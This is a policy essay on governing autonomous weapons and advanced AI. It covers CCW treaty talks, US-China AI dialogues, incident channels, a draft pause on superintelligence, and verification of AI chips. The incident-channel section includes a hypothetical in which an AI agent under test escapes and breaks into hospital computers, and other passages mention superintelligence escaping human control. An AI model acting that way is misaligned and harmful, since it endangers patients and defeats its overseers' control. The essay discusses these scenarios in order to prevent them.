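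Supporters of a treaty answer that the law puts duties on people, who can only fulfil them if they know enough about the attack. As Anews explains, the user of an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Anyone who has to judge whether a strike would kill too many civilians must then judge in advance every strike the weapon might make. An opponent can reply that a commander can limit where and for how long the weapon operates, so that this judgement is possible. But an opponent who says this accepts that these limits matter, and supporters want to make them compulsory. Austria also warned that without shared rules, each government would interpret the law for itself.

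The December draft gives the sceptics some support. Its firm prohibitions mostly repeated existing law, and most of its newer content was in recommendations. A treaty based on it would have banned little that was legal before, so the military powers would have given up little by accepting it. Their resistance makes more sense if they worried that later meetings might tighten a binding protocol and that public opinion might turn against the weapons. India said openly that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies.

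The draft would have forbidden states to make or stockpile weapons that nobody could use lawfully, apart from a minimum number for training and countermeasures. It would also have required designers to take the rules into account. Although research was never the main target, India and Turkey still asked for assurances that no future framework would hold back legitimate research.

### Where states stood before the conference

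In September, the United States praised the experts' work and asked for more of it. It wanted to clarify how existing law applies, which it thought would almost certainly take several years, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information on their practice. *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, describes the American plan as a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument.

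China's position was harder to determine. Its September statement, which took less than a minute to read, supported developing rules within the convention and a "mutually acceptable" mandate. In a 2022 working paper, China had called some autonomous weapons unacceptable, but the features it listed for them included that nobody could stop them once they had started, which few armies would want in a weapon. A French researcher told AFP that China maintains a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

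India wanted a mandate to continue deliberations, with enough time and with room to compare how countries apply the agreed elements. It opposed any parallel set of rules outside the convention. News reports consistently list Israel among the states that oppose binding rules.

On the other side, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prohibit or limit the weapons. Their camp had grown quickly from the 42 states that made a joint statement in September 2025. By August 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to write a new protocol. Panama suggested cutting the meetings to five days if the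 parties only wanted more discussion.

A vote in October seemed to show even wider support. In the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every UN member, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations, according to both the Red Cross and AFP. AFP reported that the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it and that nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. The other 16 of the UN's 193 members evidently did not vote.

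But the vote overstates support for a treaty. The Red Cross describes the resolution as a call to negotiate "an instrument", which need not be binding, and voting for a committee resolution does not commit a country to a particular text. Only about 100 countries backed binding rules in Geneva the following month, though the number was lower partly because about a third of UN members have not joined the convention.

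### How one state can stop the rest

Under the convention, a decision passes only if no party objects. A protocol on autonomous weapons has to get through several such decisions:

1. The parties adopt an agenda, without which the formal debate can't begin.
2. They agree on a mandate, which determines what the experts may work on and for how long.
3. The experts agree on a text.
4. The parties adopt it as a protocol.
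5. Each government decides whether to join, and those that don't join aren't bound.

Any party can block any of the first four steps, so a state that opposes a treaty has four chances to stop it, and can still refuse to join if one is adopted.

An invented example shows why consensus tends to produce a weak result. Possible outcomes range from 0, for no agreement, to 10, for a strict treaty. Of the 128 parties, 100 want an 8 and 27 would accept anything. The last one wants a 2, and would rather have no agreement than anything above 3. If a two-thirds majority could decide, 86 votes would be enough and the 100 would get their 8. Under consensus, the single holdout can block anything above 3, so the strongest agreement the others can get is a 3.

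The 100 have vetoes too, so they could refuse the 3. But then everyone would get 0, and the holdout minds that much less than they do. All the parties have the same legal veto, but it is most useful to a state that can accept failure. In September Brazil called a mere continuation of the old mandate unacceptable. Late in the November talks, its ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told journalists, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands."

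### The week in Geneva

The Review Conference opened on Monday 16 November. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and he appealed for one again in a video message. Russia then objected to letting observers, such as the European Union and campaign groups, take part in the debate. The objection blocked the agenda, and proceedings stopped before noon. Six hours later the conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was still trying to resolve the dispute.

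Delegates talked informally behind closed doors for much of the week. The talks overran on Friday, and the delegates had to leave the main hall because technicians needed it for the opening ceremony of the world chess championship match. *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*, an AFP report carried by Head Topics, describes them packed into a smaller room upstairs, and 15 of them at one point conferring on a staircase. They finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

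The seven-country proposal failed. A compromise draft that AFP saw overnight would have started negotiations on a framework protocol, which would mainly have set out how existing law applies. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports Thöni's explanation that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

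The experts will therefore meet again in 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and then recommend what legal form it should take. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding agreement was "still open", Anews reports. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) that states had agreed to just talk about the issue "for the 14th year".

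The new mandate is still somewhat stronger than the one from 2023. The experts must now work on an instrument, rather than on elements that might go into one, and they must decide its legal form. But they can decide this only by consensus, and the states that opposed a binding treaty this time can oppose it again in 2028.

### Who blocked more?

Accounts differ on who was to blame that week. Campaigners mostly blamed Russia, but also criticised the United States. An anonymous diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing a process focused on negotiations. Meyer disagreed, saying "Nobody's innocent" and suggesting that other countries were behind Russia. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan for binding rules.

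These accounts are easier to reconcile if they concern different decisions. Russia caused the dispute over observers, so the conference lost days of formal meetings and could not review the convention's existing protocols. Russia may also have been the last open opponent of negotiations of any kind. But the United States and Israel had voted against negotiations only a month earlier, and the United States wanted a non-binding result. Even if Russia had given way on everything, a mandate for a binding treaty would probably have failed. Because Russia objected, other governments also did not have to state their own objections in public.

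### The way round consensus

Supporters of a treaty could also leave the convention. Other governments have done so twice.

In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines, the kind that explode when a person steps on them. Canada then invited every willing government to return to Ottawa in 1997 and sign a complete ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, so no single state could block it. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and withdrew when it didn't get them. That December, 122 states signed the treaty.

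States banned cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, in a similar way. After CCW talks stalled in 2006, Norway started a separate process, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in 2008. Each treaty took less than a year and a half from the first invitation to an agreed text.

The two treaties achieved a lot among the countries that joined. Members of the mine ban destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and members of the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all their declared stocks by the end of 2023. Stigma also had some effect on countries that didn't join. The United States never joined the mine ban, but its forces almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after 1991.

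However, the treaties banning mines and cluster munitions failed to bind the main military powers. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel joined neither. In 2021 Anews still reported that both weapons were practically outlawed worldwide. Since then Russia has laid vast numbers of mines in Ukraine, and both sides have fired cluster munitions, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the mine ban. Lithuania also left the cluster munition treaty.

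The same approach would probably achieve less for autonomous weapons. A country that joins the mine ban gives up mines it could otherwise have laid, and anyone can recognise a mine. A legal drone and a forbidden one may differ only in their software, which would make a ban harder to check. Many armies had also come to see mines as dispensable, but they expect autonomy to become more useful. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban would do little if dozens of countries adopted it but none of them made the weapons. Singapore argued in September 2026 that a premature treaty without the most capable states would hardly be effective.

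An outside process might also attract fewer countries than the October vote suggests. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea also warned against fragmentation. Stop Killer Robots has named the General Assembly as an alternative, because a majority there could start negotiations. Panama has pointed to Article 8 of the convention, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference to consider a new protocol. That would prevent a veto on starting talks, though adopting a protocol would probably still require consensus.

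The case for negotiating outside the consensus process is that a treaty can begin with willing states and establish a norm, a shared expectation about how states should behave. Arms companies in member countries would lose a legal market at home, and an army that used forbidden weapons alongside allies would have to explain itself. These benefits are modest, but the consensus process has produced no binding rule in more than twelve years.

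### What the fighting since 2022 has changed

Nobody knows how often autonomous weapons have attacked people or vehicles without human approval. Reuters mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Activists quoted by the Los Angeles Times say that drones able to strike on their own have already been used in some instances, though not widely. But as Anews notes, public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack. For example, a video of a drone hitting a truck doesn't show whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

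Jamming gives armies an incentive to make drones more autonomous. A pilot steers a small attack drone by radio, so the enemy can defeat it by jamming the signal. If software takes over for the last few hundred metres, the drone can still hit a target that the pilot has already chosen. A drone that can do only this doesn't meet the experts' definition. If jamming covers a wider area, the pilot can't see any targets, so it helps if the drone can look for one itself. A drone that does so meets the definition, although its airframe and camera may be identical to the first drone's. An army can therefore turn the first kind of drone into the second with a software update in the middle of a war, when it has the strongest reasons to do so.

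The use of early autonomous weapons in war has made agreement harder, partly because a treaty would now have to restrain armies that already use them. Campaigners suspect that Russia tried to keep observers out of the November debate to avoid criticism of its own alleged use of such weapons in Ukraine. Chesterman writes that many governments that support Ukraine have quietly tolerated its use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. That will make it harder for them to condemn an enemy for using them. He compares their tolerance with NATO's intervention in Kosovo in 1999, which some lawyers defended as illegal but legitimate, and which Russia later cited to justify its annexation of Crimea.

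The neighbours of Russia that left the mine ban concluded that they could not safely give up a weapon their most likely enemy was using. They could reach the same conclusion about autonomous drones, especially if Russia stayed outside a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The fighting has also increased support for a treaty, since more states became ready to negotiate as reports of the weapons' use accumulated. Chesterman argues that major changes in international order usually follow a crisis, and that the taboo on chemical weapons owes much to the gas attacks of the First World War. A massacre by autonomous weapons might similarly make it hard for the military powers to keep refusing. But states banned the use of chemical weapons only in 1925, after gas had injured about a million people.

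## How could the major powers agree on limits?

What governments will accept could also change more slowly, without a massacre. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how a norm develops in three stages.

### How a norm spreads

A norm begins when a few committed people, whom Finnemore and Sikkink called norm entrepreneurs, persuade some governments that a practice is wrong. The norm then spreads rapidly, as other governments adopt it partly because others have done so and they don't want to look like outlaws. Eventually hardly anyone argues about it, just as few officers today ask whether they may shoot enemy medics.

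Finnemore and Sikkink thought that a norm rarely starts to spread rapidly before about a third of all states have adopted it. The landmine ban fits this pattern. About 60 states, close to a third of the total, supported it by May 1997, and 122 signed the treaty that December. But some states matter more than others, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. In October 2026, 84% of the UN's members voted for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

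Realist scholars doubt that norms restrain powerful states much, and think rivals agree only where their interests already match. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related argument in 1996 that governments keep most of their treaties largely because they mostly sign treaties that require little they wouldn't have done anyway.

Telling the two views apart would require a case in which a powerful state gave up something useful because others disapproved. The United States almost stopped laying mines after 1991, which may be such a case, though realists can reply that its army had other weapons for the job. The departure of five of Russia's neighbours from the mine ban supports the realists more clearly. Disapproval seems to make governments more reluctant to use a weapon, but a government that fears invasion will use it anyway.

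If the realists are right, the United States and China are likely to agree first on measures that require little of either and benefit both, such as warning each other about accidents, and to avoid limits on anything that might win them a war. Their record since 2024 looks much like this.

But interests depend partly on beliefs. A government that believed superintelligence would probably escape its makers' control would want limits for selfish reasons. Campaigners can therefore change a state's interests by changing its beliefs, and some are trying. Scher and colleagues report that in late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people might lose control of the technology. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human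 control of military SI*, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. In Finnemore and Sikkink's terms, this norm is still in its first stage.

### Promises about military AI

The US and Chinese leaders made their first joint promise about military AI in November 2024. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The promise was probably easy to make, since no leader is eager to hand that decision to a machine. It did not cover software that might give a president a false warning of incoming enemy missiles.

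The United States launched a broader declaration on military AI in February 2023. It isn't legally binding, but governments that endorse it promise to review whether their systems are lawful, test them thoroughly, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began the same month in The Hague. They drew more governments at first, but neither major power endorsed the later outcomes.

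| Summit | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to action, about 60 states | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for action, about 60 states | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Set of principles, 35 of the 85 states present | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

This is the opposite of Finnemore and Sikkink's second stage. The later documents were more specific, which may explain part of the decline. If so, governments were more willing to endorse the principle than the measures that might follow from it.

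On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Pacific economies. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He also described the agreement more narrowly, saying that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

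The two versions would have very different effects on robots. Suppose a general approves an attack, and 200 drones then spend an hour finding and destroying tanks. The narrow version would allow this because a person was involved in starting the operation. The broad version might require a person to approve each strike, which would rule out most of the autonomous weapons that states have been discussing in Geneva.

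Nobody can check which version the leaders had in mind. The agreement appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA, so for now we have only an American official's account of the conversation. Centrum.cz reports that China's foreign ministry said only that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

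### The dialogue and the missing meeting

Officials from the two governments also held a first dialogue on AI more generally in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later. They agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The two official accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government called them the AI Dialogue. The White House said both sides had agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"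 dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before the November round, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a Chinese social media account linked to the state broadcaster, described more detailed aims: to agree on what counts as a major risk, to settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and to give more countries a voice.

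It is unclear whether that round took place. 聯合新聞網, a Taiwanese news site, reported that both sides had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. A column in Caixin on 24 November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, still described it as due that month. No report of the meeting or its results seems to have appeared since. The leaders' own meeting produced general statements. Global Times reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed to write an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

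The dialogue is also tied to trade, because it belongs to the same talks as tariffs. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Either government could cancel the next safety meeting in protest over chips. But the officials in charge of trade have direct access to both leaders, and they already have to meet often.

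### What an incident channel needs

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, when the agent escapes and gets into the computers of an American hospital group. Some of the hospitals have to turn ambulances away. The company knows it was an accident, but the Americans can see only an intrusion from China.

Beijing can't warn anyone about an AI incident until it learns of it, and the company involved may keep quiet out of embarrassment or fear of punishment while it tries to regain control. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, therefore thinks both countries would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, the two governments could use the channel to share only what the press had already reported.

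Then an official has to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The two sides might exchange notices every week under Triolo's trigger, and people who get too many warnings stop reading them. But a warning might come too late to prevent harm if they waited for Chan's threshold. They could instead use a routine notice between technical staff for any escape across the border and an urgent call once somebody might get hurt.

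The right people also have to answer. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff on each side, perhaps at the institutes that already test AI for safety. In the hospital case, an engineer in Beijing could tell an engineer in Washington which internet addresses to block, while a diplomat would first have to find an engineer. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks news of an incident that affected nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

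The hardest part is deciding what to share. To stop the agent, the Americans would want to know how it got in and what it can do. But telling them would also reveal how capable the Chinese model is, and perhaps a method of attack that American intelligence could reuse. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. They could agree to share only what the other side needs to limit the damage, and promise not to use what they learn for sanctions or prosecutions.

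Even a complete message might not be believed. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an article by Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would assure the other that a deliberate attack wasn't under way. A phone call wouldn't prove this, since an attacker would also call it an accident. It helps if the two sides have already exchanged honest notices about small accidents. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

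Their militaries' experience shows that such a habit can be fragile. In August 2022, Beijing suspended a hotline because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to reopen it in November 2023, but they rarely used it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. If a channel closes during a political quarrel, it is unavailable when people are most likely to mistake an accident for an attack.

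The US-China talks on ships and aircraft may be a better model. The two navies have written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, and each year they review how well both sides have followed them (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). An AI channel could have a similar yearly review that lists incidents and how long each notice took. The review would give officials something to do in quiet years and show each side whether the other had reported honestly.

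### A draft agreement against superintelligence

The most detailed plan for a firm limit is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Other states with a lot of power or influence over AI development might join later, but Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that few governments have to approve a change. A technical body would coordinate the limits on chips, large training runs and research.

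By one estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too but nobody else did, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. The agreement therefore has to cover everyone, though two governments could start it.

Scher and colleagues expect most countries to follow once the two powers agree. Members would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and their officials might face sanctions and visa bans. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work. The plan's main text doesn't define these means, but they could presumably include sabotage or force. Two nuclear powers would then be threatening a third country over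 its AI work, possibly on disputed evidence.

The agreement would not have a fixed length. Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift it once researchers had reliably solved problems of alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want) for years, experts agreed that their methods worked, and the world had strong controls against misuse. They think this could take decades, so the people who sign the agreement might not live to see it lifted. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they aren't confident that it would be long enough.

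They admit that the political will for all this doesn't exist, so they propose building up to it in stages. The first would build confidence and openness between governments, and each later stage would require more of them. The September dialogue and the incident channel fit the description of a first stage, although neither government has said it plans a second.

Slowing down is a milder demand than a halt, and the title of the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* reflects this idea. In an example with invented numbers, the largest training runs use four times as much computing each year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together, these produce a twelvefold gain each year. A rule that let the largest runs only double each year would reduce this to a sixfold gain, so progress that would have taken two years would take almost three.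 Governments would need a stricter limit or some control over algorithms to gain more time.

### The objections in Washington and Beijing

The American government objects to any limit that would slow its companies. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" or anything that would stifle the technology, though he also called for care, VOA reports. The next day he said the two countries could work together on safeguards but added, "Whoever wins SI wins," according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that believes moving faster makes it safer could respond to evidence of new dangers by wanting to speed up.

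China has a different reason to refuse a halt. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position loses more from a halt than one that has given up. McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that the US-China relationship would allow.

The details of a limit determine which power loses more. In an invented example, the leader can use 100 units of computing for its largest training run, and the follower can use 40.

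| Rule | Leader after two years | Follower after two years | Likely objector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze at their present level | 100 | 40 | Follower |
| Neither may exceed 100 | 100 | Up to 100 | Leader |
| Each may double every year | 400 | 160 | Follower |

Freezing both sides at their current levels locks in the leader's advantage, while a shared ceiling removes it. A speed limit can also favour whoever is ahead when it begins. If each side doubles its total twice, the ratio between them stays the same, but a gap of 60 units grows to 240.

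The draft agreement would partly reduce the leading country's advantage and partly preserve it. Both countries would face the same limit on computing power for new training, far below what their best companies have already used, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks. But people could go on using existing models, so a country that already had the strongest ones would keep that advantage, because its rivals would not be allowed to train models to match.

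Chinese scholars already suspect that Washington wants such an arrangement. Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The same article calls three-way nuclear negotiations neither fair nor realistic, because China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. China could also object to limits on chips on the grounds that it has fewer of them than the United States.

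Other countries have more reason to worry about who would be in charge, because under the draft two governments would decide which AI research the rest of the world could do and when to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues answer that a race could leave even fewer people in control, and they expect safeguards such as narrow legal powers and openness to reduce abuse. India or Brazil, for example, might accept that comparison and still refuse a plan that gave it no vote. It would also be hard to call the agreement a safety measure if the two powers had better AI for their own governments than they allowed anyone else.

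### Two powers, a willing group or the UN

An agreement between the United States and China has the best chance of including the states that matter most, and it needs only two signatures. It would also suit Trump, who objects to global rules but has agreed to talks with Xi. China makes nearly all humanoid robots and the United States supplies many of the chips inside them, so the two could set worldwide limits on humanoids almost by themselves. They couldn't do that for attack drones, because Turkey exports them and Ukraine builds them by the million.

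A group of willing states can agree on stricter rules because reluctant governments stay outside. Such a group could be useful where its members are important customers. If Europe, Japan and South Korea all required the same safety feature in a robot, Chinese makers would probably install it. The group would have much less influence over superintelligence or the weapons of countries that never joined. Its best hope there would be the process Finnemore and Sikkink described, in which a norm becomes so common that ignoring it is embarrassing.

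China's foreign ministry says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside talks with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Every country has a seat at the UN, which would partly answer the complaint about concentrated power. But a General Assembly majority can't force the United States or China to do anything, and the consensus talks in Geneva have yet to produce a binding rule, so China can endorse the UN with little risk of facing a limit soon.

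Countries can also use these approaches in sequence. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years in bilateral and three-way talks on nuclear testing before other countries joined their 1963 treaty. A similar order seems sensible for incident notices, since two countries can test a procedure and then offer it to others. The reverse order suits product safety, because Europe already has rules and the largest maker has a commercial reason to meet them.

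### Four possible first agreements on robots

Talks between Washington and Beijing have so far been about AI models, even though the two countries have restricted trade in each other's robots. Neither government has formally proposed any of the following limits on robots to the other, so the predictions about who would resist them are inferences from what governments, armies and companies have done before.

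**Notice of serious incidents.** The September agreement would cover robots if a failure of a robot's AI counted as an AI incident, but neither government has said that it does. A government might have to give notice when outsiders take over more than a thousand robots sold abroad, or when the same fault kills people in several places. Such a takeover is plausible because researchers have already found flaws in household robots and robot dogs.

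Robot makers, especially Chinese ones, would probably resist reporting security flaws. The American government used such flaws to justify its import ban, so a company that reported a new one would be supplying evidence for another ban. Intelligence agencies on both sides might object too, because they can use unreported flaws to spy. A promise not to use the reports in trade cases would ease the companies' concern, but it would be hard to enforce because officials would still know about the flaws. Still, even a narrow agreement to tell the other side which robots to disconnect would protect people in both countries.

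The major powers could agree to keep weapons off general-purpose robots. Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other organisations promised to do so in 2022, and the Massachusetts bill would have turned part of that promise into law. No major military power has proposed such a ban. The American and Chinese armies have both tested armed robot dogs, and companies such as Foundation hope to sell them humanoids. A ban that covered armies would therefore meet strong resistance from both the armies and the companies.

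An agreement that exempts armies might be possible. Each government would ban companies and private owners from arming general-purpose robots, and ban manufacturers from exporting armed ones except to another state's armed forces. The US and Chinese governments already share an interest in this, since neither wants criminals to own robot dogs with rifles. Police forces would ask for an exception, and some would get it. The main weakness is that the agreement wouldn't restrict armies, the buyers with the most money and the best weapons. But their exemption would be in writing, and campaigners could try to narrow it later.

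**A guaranteed means of shutdown** has unusually broad support, though its supporters have very different machines in mind. The European machinery rules require that a supervisor be able to stop a moving machine remotely. Supporters of the American declaration promise to be able to deactivate military systems that go wrong, and China's 2022 paper listed being impossible to stop among the features that make a weapon unacceptable.

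Makers of civil robots would mostly object to the cost and security risk of a required remote stop. Anyone who stole the code could halt every robot that uses it, perhaps including those that deliver medicine in a hospital. The agreement could instead require a stop button on each machine and a separate remote code for each owner.

A more basic problem is that a jammed drone can't receive an order to stop, and enemy jamming is part of the reason armies want autonomy. If a drone stopped whenever it lost contact, the enemy could defeat it by jamming its signal. With a timer, an officer could set a drone to search a valley for 30 minutes and then disarm itself, with or without a signal. That limits how long a mistake can last, but nobody could call a jammed drone back if a school bus came down the road in the tenth minute. Armies would probably accept timers and reject anything that required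 a constant link.

**Limits on robots that build robots.** The Foresight Institute, an American nanotechnology organisation, proposed guidelines against tiny machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment, and Ray Kurzweil endorsed the idea in 2000. No government has proposed a similar rule for robots. Such a rule would have to exempt ordinary factories, because robotic arms already help to make other robots. A workable rule might require international permission for any site that could make complete robots, including their motors and gears, without people.

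China would have the most to lose from limits, since it installs more factory robots than all other countries together and its workforce is shrinking. The United States would also have reason to refuse, because it wants to make more goods at home and factories without workers would let it do so despite high wages. Each would also fear that, while it waited for a permit, the other might double its industry every year.

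One good reason to try this early is that no such factory exists yet. A limit agreed in 2027 would not reduce either country's production or force any company to close a plant. Once a factory needs only a handful of people, its owners will question why they have to stay, and a rival government will want to inspect the factory before it believes they are still there.

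## Could compliance be checked?

An inspector can check whether people still work in a robot factory by standing at the gate and counting them. Other limits are harder to check because they depend on things an inspector can't observe this way, such as what a researcher is trying to invent or what a drone will do after its next software update.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe verification as anything that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, argue that even an imperfect check is useful if it makes cheating more expensive.

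| Stage | What an inspector could observe | What would stay hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Research | People, papers, code, records of experiments | Ideas, and small experiments on a few chips |
| Training | Chips, data centres, electricity use | What the chips are calculating |
| Production | Factories, joints, finished robots | Factories and suppliers that nobody declared |
| Finished machines | Weapon mounts, stop buttons, the software installed that day | The software installed the next day |

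The INF Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors needed a way to tell them apart. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), experts built a detector that did this by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Two drones that differ only in their software give off no such signal, so inspectors could not distinguish them this way.

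### Finding the chips

Most plans for checking AI development start with hardware, because software spreads easily and is hard to monitor, as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) points out. Only a few companies can make the hardware. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a data centre. Owners would enter their chips in a central register and report every sale. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set this up in less than a year if they wanted to.

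The chips already in use are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but found which buildings held the chips for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI was looking for large sites and relied on public sources, so governments with intelligence agencies could do better. But hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner.

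Satellites can help identify the largest data centres, mainly by their distinctive cooling equipment. They work reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The draft superintelligence agreement would require monitoring for any group of more than 16 such chips. Between those two sizes, inspectors would depend on sales records, electricity data and informants. This gap matters more every year because better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a job. If they keep cutting it to a third annually, a job that now takes 10,000 chips would take 16 in about six years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of such an agreement to fail.

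Known chips are easier to keep track of. One way is for a server to send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the message goes there and back within four thousandths, the chip can't be more than 600 kilometres away. This reveals very little about what the chip is doing, but it works only if the chip can prove its identity securely.

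Experts disagree about how soon this method could be ready. Avellar and Grunewald rate it as highly effective and think it could be in place in about a year. Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts location tracking through the chip's own hardware in its lowest category of readiness. The experts disagree partly because they have different opponents in mind. Avellar and Grunewald want to make export controls work against smugglers, while Scher and Thiergart assume a state that might spend billions of dollars on cheating.

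Inspectors can also visit a data centre, compare serial numbers with the register and install cameras to check that chips don't leave. The technology exists, but visits are labour-intensive and foreign governments may not welcome them. Smugglers may also try to deceive inspectors. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the alleged scheme included such an attempt. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether equipment works and confirm in advance whom they will meet.

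### Checking what the chips do

A register can't show whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would have to account for how the chips' time is used.

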